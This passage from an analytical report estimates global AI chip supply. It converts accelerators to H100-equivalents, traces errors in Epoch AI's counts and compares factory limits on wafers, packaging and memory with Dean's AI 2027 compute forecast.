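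Market forecasts are much larger and differ even on the market's current size. MarketsandMarkets valued the neuromorphic market at $28.5 million in 2024 and expected it to reach $1.3 billion by 2030, a 46-fold increase. Grand View Research put it at $5.3 billion in 2023, about four times MarketsandMarkets' forecast for 2030, and expected about $20 billion by 2030.

The $5.3 billion can't be revenue from chips like those described here. It is almost twice what Altera, an established maker with customers in a dozen industries, earned in the same year. Grand View Research probably includes software, services or conventional AI chips under the same name. The $28.5 million is possible, but would require about 70 companies of BrainChip's size, or a lot of research contracts. Neither figure is a sound basis for estimating units.

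### Whether either class could grow quickly

The best argument for neuromorphic chips is their energy efficiency. Intel rated Hala Point at more than 15 trillion 8-bit operations a second per watt. An H100 performs 1,979 trillion a second at up to 700 watts, or about 2.8 trillion per watt, so Hala Point was more than five times as efficient by these ratings. But Intel's test network was far sparser than a typical language model, with only a tenth of its original connections and only about a tenth of its neurons active at a time.

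Memory also limits neuromorphic chips. Hala Point has 128 billion synapses, the connections that store its weights, or about 111 million per chip. If each synapse holds one weight, a model with 8 billion weights needs 72 chips. A single B300 GPU can hold more than 30 copies of the same model.

Spiking neural networks are also difficult to train. Developers train a neural network by nudging each weight in the direction that reduces the error, which requires a smooth relation between the weight and the output. A spiking neuron either fires or doesn't, so a tiny change in a weight usually doesn't change the output. Researchers get around this by treating the threshold as a smooth curve during training, but they generally run that training on GPUs. A breakthrough in spiking networks could therefore raise demand for GPUs first.

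Some of these chips could be easier to produce in larger numbers because they use older factory processes. SpiNNaker2, for example, uses a 22-nanometre process, so it does not need TSMC's most advanced lines. Designers tend to lose this advantage as they seek more speed. Intel made Loihi 2 on Intel 4, one of its newer processes, and Cherney reports that Altera is developing FPGAs for TSMC's 3- and 2-nanometre processes.

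The main obstacle for FPGAs is software. An engineer has to describe a circuit and wait, often for hours, while a program fits it to the chip. GPU customers can use CUDA, Nvidia's mature programming platform, which Edge AI and Vision Alliance credits for much of Nvidia's GPU market share of over 90 per cent. Altera hopes to narrow the gap with AI agents. TECH+'s *FPGAのロジック容量を最大4倍に、Alteraが次世代「Agilex 2X」の技術詳細を説明* (2026) describes QuartusIQ, a design tool that Altera says cuts development time by up to 50 per cent. If coding agents become good at circuit design, this barrier could fall faster than past experience suggests. But engineers could also use them to design ASICs, which would lower the volume at which an ASIC becomes cheaper than an FPGA.

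Altera's next FPGA family, the Agilex 2X, offers up to four times the logic capacity of the company's earlier high-end chips, but it is unlikely to ship in large volumes before 2028. ServerNews' *Altera представила семейство FPGA Agilex 2X* (2026) reports that engineering samples will ship only in the second half of 2027. The family's fast Ethernet connections also suggest that many of the chips will go into networks.

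Hussain sees a larger opportunity in robots, which he says could create a market of $100 billion to several hundred billion dollars over a decade. Reaching $100 billion would take a billion robots with $100 of FPGAs each, or more than 300 million with $300 each. Those chips would not be in data centres.

Independent forecasts are much lower. Edge AI and Vision Alliance's *Generative AI Reshapes the Global Processor Market, Driving Unprecedented Growth* (2025) forecasts that the entire FPGA market will reach $8 billion by 2030, supported mainly by demand from cars. It forecasts $17 billion for DPUs, so demand for chips that help with networking could grow a lot without most of it going to FPGAs. Even if every FPGA sold in 2030 ran neural networks, FPGA sales would equal only 2.4 per cent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue over the four quarters to October 2026, which was about $334 billion.

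So few neuromorphic chips are made that even very fast growth would take years to add much to the supply of AI hardware. If production doubled every year from the average of 1,300 a year, makers would produce about 42,000 chips in the fifth year. Broadcom supplied Google with more TPUs than that in an average week of 2025.

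## Adding the classes together in one unit of compute

In 2025 chipmakers sold roughly 10 million AI accelerators for data centres. Nvidia's B300 had about ten times the rated speed of Cambricon's Siyuan 590. To add such different chips together, a forecaster converts each model to H100-equivalents (H100e):

total H100e = sum over all models of (units × rated speed ÷ H100's rated speed)

Every speed in the formula has to use the same number format, because a chip can usually do twice as many 8-bit operations a second as 16-bit ones. The speeds also have to be "dense", unlike the doubled figures that makers often advertise as well, which assume that half of the weights are zero and that the chip skips them. Epoch AI uses dense 8-bit speeds because it believes AI developers now widely use 8-bit numbers for both inference and training. The H100's dense 8-bit speed is 1,979 trillion operations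 a second.

### The chips sold in 2025

For three of the makers the calculation is short:

Amazon: 1,100,000 Trainium2s × 0.67 = 740,000 H100e

Huawei: 200,000 Ascend 910Bs × 0.34 + 600,000 Ascend 910Cs × 0.77 = 530,000 H100e

Cambricon: 110,000 Siyuan 590s × 0.26 = 29,000 H100e

Huawei's conversion rates are uncertain. The company has published no 8-bit speed for the 910C, so Epoch AI assumes it is twice the 16-bit speed. Versions of the 910B range from 280 to 400 trillion 16-bit operations a second. Including the uncertainty in unit counts as well, the 90% interval for Huawei is 450,000 to 620,000 H100e.

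Nvidia, Google and AMD each sold several models, which Epoch AI lists by quarter in its January 2026 table. That table is incomplete for the last quarter of 2025. Voronoi's *Ranked*, a later chart that uses the same measure, gives 2.96 million H100e for Nvidia in that quarter, 976,000 for Google and 226,000 for AMD. Together the two sources cover the year:

| Maker | Chips | H100e | Share of chips | Share of compute |
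|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 4.5 million | 8.93 million | 45% | 65% |
| Google | 3.0 million | 2.84 million | 30% | 21% |
| Amazon (Trainium2) | 1.1 million | 0.74 million | 11% | 5% |
| AMD | 0.4 million | 0.69 million | 4% | 5% |
| Huawei | 0.8 million | 0.53 million | 8% | 4% |
| Cambricon | 0.1 million | 0.03 million | 1% | 0.2% |
| Total | 9.9 million | 13.8 million | | |

The unit counts for Google and AMD are approximate because they are based on the assumption that the average chip was as fast in the fourth quarter as in the third. The total leaves out Amazon's Trainium3 and the smaller makers. It is consistent with Epoch AI's statement that these companies sold over 10 million H100e in 2025.

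### Counting operations or counting bits

Dean's *Compute Forecast*, written for the AI 2027 scenario, converts chips by total processing performance (TPP) instead. TPP is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers used. The H100 scores about 15,800 whether one uses its 8-bit speed (1,979 × 8) or its 16-bit speed, which is half as high. TPP is the same at both precisions for any chip whose speed halves when the bit length doubles.

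Cambricon's Siyuan 590 doesn't fit this pattern, at least on its published specifications. Epoch AI found three figures for it:

| Published figure | H100e per chip | H100e for the 110,000 sold in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 512 trillion 8-bit operations a second | 0.26 | 29,000 |
| TPP of 4,493 | 0.28 | 31,000 |
| 345 trillion 16-bit operations a second (TPP of 5,520) | 0.35 | 38,000 |

The chip's weight varies by about a third, mostly because the sources disagree. A TPP of 4,493 would mean 562 trillion 8-bit operations or 281 trillion 16-bit ones, and neither matches the other two figures. The difference of 9,000 H100e is less than 0.1 per cent of the year's total.

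The choice of number format could matter far more for Nvidia. The company rates the B300 at about 15,000 trillion dense 4-bit operations a second, three times its 8-bit speed. That gives a TPP of 60,000 at 4 bits and 40,000 at 8 bits, so the chip could count as 3.8 H100e or 2.5. A forecaster who uses TPP has to say which format each score comes from.

Dean's minimum of about a quarter of an H100 is a TPP of 4,000. Nvidia's H20 for China, with a TPP of 2,368, and Google's TPU v5e, with a little over 3,000 (0.2 H100e), both fall below it. Excluding these two models would remove 2.4 million chips from the 2024 count, or about 30 per cent of all the AI accelerators sold that year, but only about 8 per cent of the compute. Forecasters who use different minimums can therefore disagree widely about units and still nearly agree about H100e.

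### What rated speed misses

A chip's rated speed is the speed it would reach if its arithmetic circuits never had to wait for data from memory or, when a model is split across several chips, for results from the others. Epoch AI calls operations per second the single most useful measure but an imperfect proxy for real performance.

Counting chips in H100-equivalents (H100e) leaves out differences in memory. The H200 does arithmetic as fast as the H100, so it counts as 1 H100e, but it has 141 gigabytes of memory instead of 80. A buyer who serves a language model can therefore fit more users' conversations on an H200 at once.

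*Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian news report, describes an alternative that Epoch AI introduced in November 2026, the Inference Performance Index. The index estimates how many requests a chip can serve at once when an AI agent has already stored a context of 262,000 tokens and each request adds about 1,000 more. The chip has to hold every user's stored context in memory and read it again for each new token, so the index depends heavily on memory size and speed. It also accounts for the links between chips and for arithmetic with fewer bits.

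By this measure a GB300, which is a B300 sold with Nvidia's own CPU, can do eight times the work of an H200, although its rated speed is only about 2.5 times as high. In mid-2026 the two Blackwell generations made up 50 per cent of the world's rated compute but 73 per cent of its capacity for this kind of inference. Over the previous year that capacity grew 4.6-fold, while rated compute grew 2.6-fold. A forecaster who used H100e to estimate how many AI agents the world's chips could run would therefore underestimate the growth.

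The index is also calculated from specifications, so its predictions can be wrong. When Epoch AI tested it with the model Kimi K3, the GB300 reached only about half the predicted throughput. The index does not account for immature software, and good software for a new chip can take months to develop. The gap between the two growth rates may also narrow. Epoch AI estimates a 2.2-fold gain from the GB300 to Nvidia's next chip, the Vera Rubin VR200, compared with eightfold for the previous step.

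Utilisation, the share of a chip's rated speed that its owner gets in practice, is a separate problem. Dean assumes 40 per cent for training runs. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* assumes that inference chips in use run at 40 to 70 per cent, and that only 10 to 30 per cent of China's fleet is working at a given moment. It uses the midpoint of the second range to estimate China's stock from demand. The workloads need at least 558,000 H100e, and dividing by 20 per cent gives 2.8 million, close to the 2.7 million that a colleague reached by counting chips.

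The match depends on the assumed percentage. At 10 per cent the answer would have been 5.6 million and at 30 per cent 1.9 million, and nobody has good data on the true figure. Estimates of demand are therefore a weak check on chip counts. H100e is a better measure of the compute the hardware could deliver than of the compute its owners actually get from it.

### Why spiking chips have no exchange rate

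For neuromorphic chips, even the rated speed is hard to define. An H100 does a fixed number of multiplications for a given network and input, whereas a spiking chip's work depends on how many of its neurons fire. Hala Point's sparse test network, with a tenth of the connections and about a tenth of the neurons active, needed only about one in a hundred of the full network's multiplications. Counting all of the full network's multiplications therefore gives a speed about 100 times as high as counting only those the machine carried out. A spike also has no bit width in the usual sense, so TPP doesn't give a clear rating either.

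Running the same task on both kinds of chip avoids this problem, since it doesn't matter how each chip reaches the answer. SemiAnalysis' *About InferenceX* describes a benchmark of this type for ordinary accelerators. The benchmark runs the same language models on different chips and software, and its tasks include a long coding task of the kind AI agents do. It reports tokens per second per GPU or per user, and cost per million tokens, according to Tom's Hardware's *InferenceMAX AI benchmark tests software stacks, efficiency, and TCO*, which covers the benchmark under its earlier name.

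Such a benchmark gives a reliable ratio between two chips only for one model, one software version and one speed of service. Larger batches raise a GPU's output but make each user wait longer, so chip A might outperform chip B when slow responses are acceptable but not when users need fast ones. Software also improves from month to month, and SemiAnalysis warns that fixed benchmarks quickly go out of date. A forecaster who converted every chip this way would have to revise the compute of chips sold years ago whenever their software improved.

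Comparing chips on a shared task is even less useful for spiking chips. They suit tasks such as listening for one spoken word, which nobody buys an H100 to do. Even if a spiking chip did this with a hundredth of the energy an H100 needs, we couldn't infer how well it would run a large language model, which might not fit in its memory. It is more practical to list the number of neuromorphic chips separately and leave them out of the H100e total.

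### Deloitte's 2018 mix in compute

Converting Deloitte's minimum chip sales for 2018 to compute requires a typical speed for each kind of chip, and only the GPU speed is well established. Nvidia rated the V100, its main Volta GPU, at 125 trillion 16-bit operations a second. The V100 has no faster 8-bit mode, so the same figure can be used to compare 8-bit speeds. Google's first-generation TPU was rated at 92 trillion 8-bit operations a second.

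The speed of each Microsoft FPGA has to be estimated. Azure's FPGAs had a combined speed of just over an exaflop in 2018. If there were 200,000 of them, each performed about 5 trillion operations a second, and a larger number of chips would lower that figure.

| Kind of chip | Minimum sales | Trillion operations a second per chip | Share of units | Share of compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPU | 500,000 | 125 | 62.5% | 86% |
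| ASIC | 100,000 | 92 | 12.5% | 13% |
| FPGA | 200,000 | 5 | 25% | 1% |

FPGAs and ASICs together make up 37.5 per cent of the chips but only 14 per cent of the compute. Nearly all of the gap comes from the FPGAs. Microsoft had just begun to test a newer Intel FPGA and reported that it performed nearly 40 trillion operations a second with very low-precision numbers. If all 200,000 FPGAs had been that fast, they would still have supplied only 10 per cent of the compute.

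The GPU share is probably a little too high, because some buyers chose older or cheaper GPUs than the V100. If the average GPU had been half as fast as the V100, GPUs would have made up 75 per cent of the compute. Converting by TPP instead raises the GPU share to 92 per cent, because it gives each of the V100's 16-bit operations twice the weight of the TPU's 8-bit operations. The extra weight is partly justified, because the V100 could train networks, while the first TPU could only run them.

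By the 8-bit measure all 800,000 chips come to about 37,000 H100e. Chipmakers sold that much on an average day in 2025.

### How errors add up

An error in one maker's count affects the total in proportion to that maker's share:

error in the total = maker's share of compute × error in its count

When Nvidia accounts for 60 per cent of compute, a 15 per cent error in the count of its chips changes the total by 9 per cent. At Nvidia's 2025 share of 65 per cent, the same error equals 1.3 million H100e, slightly more than the combined compute of all the Trainium2s and Ascends sold that year. The large correction to the Trainium2 count changed Epoch AI's total by only 4 per cent.

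Errors in the smallest classes barely change the total. If makers produced 13,000 neuromorphic chips in 2025, instead of the 1,300 a year estimated from known machines, and each was worth a whole H100, which is far too generous, the total would rise by 0.1 per cent. Even 400,000 FPGAs, the top of the range for AI use, would add only 0.3 per cent at an assumed tenth of an H100 each. A forecaster's time is better spent on estimating the price of a B300.

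If Jensen Huang's figures are right, Epoch AI counted 460,000 too few of Nvidia's Blackwell packages up to October 2025 and 300,000 too many Hoppers. Correcting both would add about 1.2 million H100e and subtract 0.3 million, raising the world's stock at the end of 2025 by a net 4 or 5 per cent.

Epoch AI combines many uncertain inputs using Monte Carlo simulation, the same method of repeated random draws it uses for its AMD count. The 90% interval is the middle 90% of the results. Low draws for some inputs tend to offset high draws for others, so the interval for the total is narrower, in percentage terms, than the intervals for its parts.

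This only holds if the errors are independent. Nvidia's sales for January to September 2025 appear in Epoch AI's table as 11 rows, one for each model in each quarter, which add up to 5.97 million H100e. The upper limit of a typical row is 15 to 20 per cent above its central estimate. There are two extreme ways to combine them:

- If the errors are independent, the gaps between the estimates and their upper limits combine as the square root of the sum of their squares. The upper limit for the nine months is then 6.4 million H100e, or 7 per cent above the estimate.
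- If all the errors have the same cause, the gaps simply add up. The upper limit is 7.0 million, or 18 per cent above the estimate.

The second case is probably closer to the truth. If Epoch AI has overestimated the price of a B200, it has undercounted B200s in every quarter, and those errors won't cancel when the quarters are added. A simulation can allow for this by drawing one price error per run and applying it to all the quarters. Adding up finished intervals from a table as if they were independent would give too narrow a range. Huang's Blackwell figure supports this, since he reported slightly more packages than all of Epoch AI's upper limits combined.

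Some errors partly offset each other. If Epoch AI credits Hopper with $9 billion that belongs to Blackwell, the revenue total stays correct, but the compute total is too low because the same money buys more compute in the newer generation. Reassigning the $9 billion would remove 300,000 Hoppers and add about 220,000 Blackwells, equivalent to 560,000 H100e, for a net gain of about 260,000 H100e.

A single source of error can also affect the estimates for several makers. Epoch AI relies on SemiAnalysis for many of its Nvidia prices, the timing of Trainium2 production and the number of Huawei's 910Cs. If SemiAnalysis is biased in one direction, the estimates for all three makers will be biased too, and a simulation that treats them as independent will not account for this. No simulation covers chips that the database omits, and those omissions can only make the total too low.

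### The world total and its growth

Several totals are in circulation, and they are easy to confuse because some describe a stock and others a flow.

| Figure | Stock or flow | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| over 15 million H100e | stock | Epoch AI's first release, January 2026 |
| 17.1 million H100e | stock | Stanford's AI Index, "early 2026" |
| about 20 million H100e | stock | chips sold by the end of 2025 |
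| over 10 million H100e | flow | chips sold during 2025 |
| 3.3 times a year | growth of the flow | quarterly sales since 2022 |
| 2.5 times a year | growth of the flow | quarterly sales since 2024 |
| 2.6 times in a year | growth of the stock | mid-2025 to mid-2026 |

Epoch AI's mid-2026 documentation gives the 20 million without a date, but the Epoch AI essay *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* places it at the end of 2025. The makers' sales since 2022 add up to about the same total, 20.4 million. About 2.9 million of the 5 million H100e increase over the January figure comes from earlier sales that the January data missed, because its coverage of Nvidia and Google stopped around the end of October.

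Business Today's *Hidden AI cost*, which reports the Stanford figure, also gives growth of 3.3 times a year and an Nvidia share of over 60 per cent. Both match Epoch AI's numbers, so the 17.1 million is probably from an earlier edition of Epoch's database and not independent confirmation.

Epoch AI describes the 3.3x annual rate as growth in total available computing capacity, which sounds like a stock, but it calculated the rate by fitting a trend line to the compute sold each quarter, which is a flow. The 90% interval is 2.7x to 4.1x, and the central rate means a doubling every seven months. The distinction would not matter much if sales had grown steadily for long enough, because the stock would then grow at the same rate as sales.

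Growth has slowed since 2023. According to Epoch AI, quarterly additions of compute grew roughly sixfold that year, when Nvidia's H100 arrived just as demand took off after ChatGPT. Since 2024 they have grown about 2.5-fold a year, doubling every nine months. The older rate of 3.3-fold a year averages the surge with the slower years after it, so 2.5 better describes current growth. Signs of a further slowdown are not statistically significant and may only reflect the gap between Nvidia's Blackwell and Rubin chips.

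Growth in the stock of compute has slowed later than growth in annual sales. By the sums above, the stock roughly tripled, from about 6.7 million H100e at the end of 2024 to 20.4 million a year later, while annual sales grew 2.7-fold. After a surge, a year's sales are large compared with everything sold before, so the stock can keep growing quickly after sales growth slows.

Epoch AI has not published a newer world total, but its growth figures allow an estimate. Makers had sold about 12.2 million H100e by mid-2025:

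12.2 million × 2.6 = about 32 million H100e by mid-2026

This implies sales of 11 million to 12 million H100e in the first half of 2026. Extending the 4.5 million H100e sold in the last quarter of 2025 at growth of 2.5 times a year gives nearly 13 million for the same six months, so the two methods roughly agree. Another 8 million to 9 million in the third quarter would bring the stock to around 40 million by the end of September. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* attributes 2 million H100e of the sales in the last quarter of 2025 to TPUs. This compute came from roughly 800,000 chips and was twice the TPU total for the quarter before.

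Press reports often present these figures as numbers of chips. In August 2026, Satariano, Mozur and colleagues wrote in *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence* that data centres held about 20 million AI chips and that the figure would double every nine months. The number of physical chips sold by the end of 2025 happened to be close to this, at about 21 million, because the average chip sold since 2022 was about as fast as an H100. But the figure was eight months old when the article appeared, and the nine-month doubling applies to the compute sold each quarter. The number of chips grows more slowly because each new generation has more compute in each package. The average TPU sold in the third quarter of 2026 was worth about 2.5 H100e, compared with 1.0 a year earlier.

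## Projecting supply from factory capacity

The simplest way to project the supply of AI chips is to extend the past trend. Chipmakers sold about 13.8 million H100e in 2025, and quarterly sales have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that continues, they will sell about 35 million in 2026 and 86 million in 2027. The trend reflects everything that has driven growth so far, including causes nobody has identified. But it contains no information about factories, so the projection would keep rising even if TSMC stopped building them.

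The alternative is to estimate how much each step of production can handle. A typical large AI chip needs processor dies, a place on a packaging line and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and a surplus of one can't make up for a shortage of another. The maximum number of chips is therefore the smallest of three limits:

- logic wafers × good dies per wafer × packaging yield ÷ dies per chip
- CoWoS wafers × packages per wafer × packaging yield
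- HBM supply × packaging yield ÷ HBM per chip

Packaging yield appears in all three because a failed package usually takes its dies and memory with it.

### The 2025 limits for an H100 and a B300

Factory capacity in 2025 can be expressed as the number of H100s, or of the much larger B300s, that the whole industry could have made if it had made only that model. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia used 377,000 CoWoS wafers that year, or 58.5 per cent of the supply, which implies a total of about 640,000. It values the HBM market at $35 billion. It also estimates that foundries produced 2.4 million wafers on the 5-nanometre family of processes, which Nvidia uses for both GPUs, by dividing TSMC's revenue by wafer prices and adding about a tenth for other foundries.

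The number of packages per wafer depends on their area. Epoch AI adds up the areas of the dies and memory stacks in a package and calculates how many packages of that size fit on a round wafer. A B300 has two dies, each close to the reticle limit of 858 square millimetres, the largest area that a lithography machine can print in one exposure. It also has eight memory stacks of 121 square millimetres each. With gaps, the total is about 2,800 square millimetres, and 17 squares of that area fit on a wafer. The same method gives about 30 packages per wafer for an H100, which has one die and six memory sites.

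Epoch AI estimates that packaging yield is 95 to 99 per cent for older designs such as the H100 and somewhat lower for Blackwell. The table assumes yields of 97 and 93 per cent respectively, 40 good dies per logic wafer, and an HBM price of $15 per gigabyte, the middle of Epoch AI's range.

| Step | Supply in 2025 | H100s possible | B300s possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic wafers | 2.4 million | 93 million | 45 million |
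| CoWoS packaging | 640,000 wafers | 18.6 million | 10.1 million |
| HBM | $35 billion | 28.3 million | 7.5 million |

Switching production from the H100 to the B300 shifts the limit on supply from packaging to memory, because a B300 takes up nearly twice as much of a CoWoS wafer but carries 3.6 times as much memory (288 gigabytes against 80). The switch cuts the maximum number of chips by 60 per cent, but total compute hardly changes because 7.5 million B300s provide about as much compute as 19 million H100s.

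The actual bottleneck also moved from packaging, the main constraint in late 2024 and early 2025, to memory later in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used 99 per cent of CoWoS capacity in the first quarter of 2025 and 84 per cent in the fourth. Their share of HBM rose from about two-thirds in 2024 to 97 per cent at the end of 2025, partly because chips were larger and partly because US export controls had cut off most Chinese buyers of HBM.

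The assumed packages per wafer fit Nvidia's accounts reasonably well. Nvidia sold about 3.25 million Blackwells and 1.25 million Hoppers in 2025. It also made roughly 1.35 million Hoppers that it had not sold, mostly because of export rules. At the rates above, all these chips would take about 295,000 CoWoS wafers. The other 82,000 wafers that Epoch AI attributes to Nvidia would hold 1.3 million Blackwells, still unfinished or unsold at the end of the year. At about $6,400 each, these Blackwells would have cost $8.3 billion to make, well within Nvidia's inventory of $21.4 billion.

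Packages are still getting bigger. TSMC said on its October 2026 earnings call that it was mass-producing packages of five times the reticle limit and developing versions of nine and 14 times. If the packages are square, a wafer holds about 12 at five times the limit, five at nine times and three at 14 times. From the smallest to the largest, the area grows 2.8-fold but the number per wafer falls fourfold, because larger squares waste more of a round wafer. TSMC is also developing a process called CoPoS, which uses rectangular panels instead of wafers.

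### Why makers produce less than the limit

The world limit assumes that every part can go to whichever company needs it. In practice, one company may have spare memory while another has dies but no memory for them. NOWnews' *狠甩三星、英特爾！台積電3奈米大爆發 締造一家獨供神話*, which summarises TrendForce research, reports that Nvidia booked wafers, packaging, HBM and glass cloth early, whereas Google failed to secure some key capacity in time and ended up with mismatched supplies. A forecaster should therefore apply the three limits to each company and add up the results, which can total less than the world limit but never more.

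Capacity figures are also easy to misread. Creative Strategies' *Masters of the Supply Chain* gives 140,000 CoWoS wafers a month as TSMC's target rate for the end of 2026, not the average for the year. If capacity rose steadily from 70,000 to 140,000, the year's output would be about 1.26 million wafers, a quarter less than 12 months at the final rate. TSMC doesn't publish a figure, and estimates of the final rate differ. Epoch AI uses 90,000 to 110,000, while TrendForce's range, given in TechSoda's *Cortex Advisory Research Note #3*, is 120,000 to 140,000.

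Measuring HBM in dollars can also make a price increase look like extra supply. If memory makers raise prices by half and produce no more memory, the market grows by half, but the number of chips it can supply stays the same. In the example above, the assumed price also determines whether memory or packaging limits production. Below about $11 per gigabyte, $35 billion would buy enough memory for more than 10.1 million B300s, and packaging would become the constraint.

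SemiAnalysis' commercial *Accelerator & HBM Model* addresses these problems by counting units of each chip model in two ways. One count starts from wafers, packaging orders and memory production, and the other tracks shipments independently. A gap between the two counts shows where parts are piling up or running short.

A rough version of this check for Nvidia in 2026 gives a higher GPU count from wafers than from revenue. Creative Strategies reports that Nvidia secured about 650,000 CoWoS wafers for the year, enough for 10 million B300s. Nvidia's revenue implies only 4.2 million to 5.3 million GPU packages in the nine months to October, so the full-year total is unlikely to pass 7.5 million. Chips packaged late in the year and sold in 2027 explain some of the difference. Rubin packages may also be larger than the B300's, so fewer would fit on each wafer. Nvidia may have lacked memory for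 some of the wafers, or the 650,000 figure may be too high.

### The AI 2027 production forecast

Dean's April 2025 forecast for the AI 2027 scenario combines the two approaches. It extends a trend for the speed of chips and uses factory limits for the quantity:

growth in compute made = growth in speed per area of silicon × growth in silicon area = 1.35 × 1.65 = 2.2 times a year

The first factor comes from a long-run trend that Epoch AI measured. Dean checked it against Nvidia's plans by projecting that a Rubin GPU would be six times as fast as an H100, with 2.4 times the die area. Speed per unit of area would then multiply by 2.5 over three years, or by about 1.35 a year.

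The second factor comes from packaging and HBM. Makers had reportedly expanded both about 2.5-fold in 2024. TSMC then announced plans to increase packaging capacity 1.6-fold a year, and SK Hynix projected the same growth in demand for HBM. Dean expected both to grow faster, doubling each year. He then divided this factor of 2 by 1.2, because newer designs are harder to make and memory makers were moving from stacks of eight layers to 12 and 16. The result is 1.67, which he rounded to 1.65. Because he assumed the same growth rate for packaging and HBM, the forecast doesn't depend on which one limits supply.

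| Year | Silicon, in H100-sized chips | Speed per area (H100 = 1) | H100e made | Stock at year-end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 5.5 million | 0.9 | 5 million | 8.5 million |
| 2025 | 9 million | 1.22 | 11 million | 18 million |
| 2026 | 16 million | 1.64 | 25 million | 40 million |
| 2027 | 25 million | 2.4 | 60 million | 100 million |

The 2027 figure is the only one that relies on the scenario's rapid AI progress. Dean expected AI companies to automate some chip design that year and to produce many specialised inference chips, which raised the forecast speed per area from 2.2 to 2.4. Without this increase, the forecast would be about 55 million H100e.

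### Sales in 2025 and 2026 against the forecast

Dean expected makers to produce 11 million H100e in 2025, but they sold about 13.8 million. His forecast for the stock at the end of the year was closer, at 18 million against about 20 million, partly because he started from too high a figure. He assumed an initial stock of 8.5 million, while Epoch AI's later data imply only 6.7 million at the end of 2024, and this error offset part of his underestimate of growth.

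Dean counts chips made while Epoch AI counts chips sold, and they convert chips to H100e differently. These differences probably can't explain a gap of 2.8 million H100e.

Packaging and memory grew at about the rate he assumed. Epoch AI's figures imply that CoWoS output rose about 1.8-fold in 2025, and the HBM market grew from $18 billion to $35 billion. His forecast was further off on chip speed, because makers replaced many slow chips, such as Nvidia's H20 and Google's TPU v5e, with much faster ones. An H20 uses about as much silicon as an H100 but has 15 per cent of its rated speed, so replacing it with a faster chip increases compute without any new factory.

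There is no full count for 2026 yet. Epoch AI's growth rates imply sales of 19 million to 21 million H100e by the end of September. If sales in the last quarter are 2.5 times those of a year earlier, the total for the year will be about 31 million, compared with Dean's 25 million, and the stock will be about 51 million instead of 40 million.

The forecast of 60 million H100e for 2027 would then require growth of only 1.9 times. Reported packaging plans point to a similar figure. Chen (2026), in *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027*, relays market talk of at least 200,000 wafers a month. Suppose monthly capacity rises from 130,000 at the end of 2026 to 200,000 a year later. The average for 2027 would be 165,000, up from 100,000 in 2026. With Dean's allowances for harder production and faster chips:

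31 million × (165,000 ÷ 100,000) ÷ 1.2 × 1.35 = about 58 million H100e

Extending the 2.5-fold trend from the same starting point would give 78 million. The same capacity calculation gives about 29 million for 2026, close to the current estimate. But it would have missed much of the growth in 2025, and it assumes that HBM supply keeps up.

### Whether wafers ran short before 2027

Dean thought a shortage of logic wafers before 2028 very unlikely. He estimated that AI accelerators had used at most 3 per cent of TSMC's 5- and 3-nanometre output in 2023, and that even if AI chip production doubled every year, they would need no more than about 40 per cent by 2027. He expected wafer supply to slow the growth of chip production only after 2027, from 1.65 times a year to about 1.25 times.

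The shortage had begun by 2026. The Decoder's *AI chips are pushing everything else off TSMC's most advanced production lines* reports a SemiAnalysis forecast that TSMC's 3-nanometre lines would run at more than 100 per cent of normal capacity in the second half of the year. In April, TrendForce's *AI Competition Turns into a Supply Chain Arms Race* (2026) listed 3-nanometre wafers, 2-nanometre wafers and packaging as bottlenecks. Chen (2026), in *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight*, found all three still in short supply in September.

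Dean's projection of the overall share was about right. Two doublings from 3 per cent make 12 per cent in 2025, and Epoch AI put the actual share for the four big designers at about 12 per cent (10 per cent in a later version of its estimate). His mistake was to treat the 5- and 3-nanometre lines as one pool. In 2026 Nvidia's Rubin, Google's newest TPUs, Amazon's Trainium3 and AMD's MI350X all needed the 3-nanometre lines at once.

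Pooling the two families hides the fact that the 3-nanometre lines are full, as a rough calculation shows. SemiAnalysis estimates that AI uses just under 60 per cent of 3-nanometre wafers in 2026. At TSMC's late-2025 production rate, that is about 960,000 wafers a year, or a quarter of the two families' combined output. Blackwell GPUs, made on the older lines, add perhaps 8 percentage points. AI's share of the pool is therefore only about a third, which is below Dean's 40 per cent and would wrongly suggest plenty of spare capacity.

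Wafers limit AI chip supply less strictly than packaging or HBM because AI companies can outbid other customers for them. The same lines make phone processors, and phone sales have weakened as memory prices rise. SemiAnalysis calculates that moving a quarter of phone makers' 3-nanometre wafers to AI would allow for another 700,000 Rubins or 1.5 million TPU v7s. The two options differ less in compute, since the wafers would yield 3.5 million H100e as TPUs or, at Dean's projection of six H100e per Rubin, 4.2 million as Rubins.

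But this reserve is shrinking. SemiAnalysis expects AI to take 86 per cent of 3-nanometre output in 2027, which leaves few wafers to buy from other users. After that, AI chip production on this process can grow only about as fast as TSMC adds capacity, so the slowdown could start a year or so earlier than Dean expected.

Sources disagree about which production step most limited supply in 2026. On the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said packaging was so tight that it limited his customers' growth. SemiAnalysis calls HBM the binding constraint for most accelerators. TechSoda reports that TrendForce expected the gap between CoWoS demand and supply to narrow from 20 per cent early in the year to 10 per cent at the end, and the constraint to move to HBM. They may all be partly right. Suppliers expand whichever step is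 most constrained, so the limits tend to converge, and different companies can face different ones.

### New capacity and new shortages

Makers can expand some steps faster than others. Chen reports that packaging equipment takes at least seven to nine months to arrive, so an order placed early in one year can add output in the next. TSMC says it takes more than five years to develop a new process, build the capacity and reach high volume. Even adding a factory for an existing process takes years.

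TSMC is adding three 3-nanometre factories, in Taiwan, Arizona and Japan, and in October it announced another in Tainan, Taiwan. Meanwhile, it is converting 5-nanometre equipment to 3-nanometre production. TecnoAndroid's *TSMC CoWoS*, citing the Taiwanese press, also describes Intel's EMIB-T, a rival packaging method that connects dies through small silicon bridges. Wei said he welcomed such alternatives because they would help TSMC sell more wafers.

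| Step | Expected capacity | Date | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-nanometre wafers, Arizona | second factory starts production | third quarter of 2027 | TSMC's plan |
| 3-nanometre wafers, Tainan | additional factory starts production | first half of 2028 | TSMC's plan |
| 2-nanometre wafers | annual output doubles | 2027 | TSMC's forecast |
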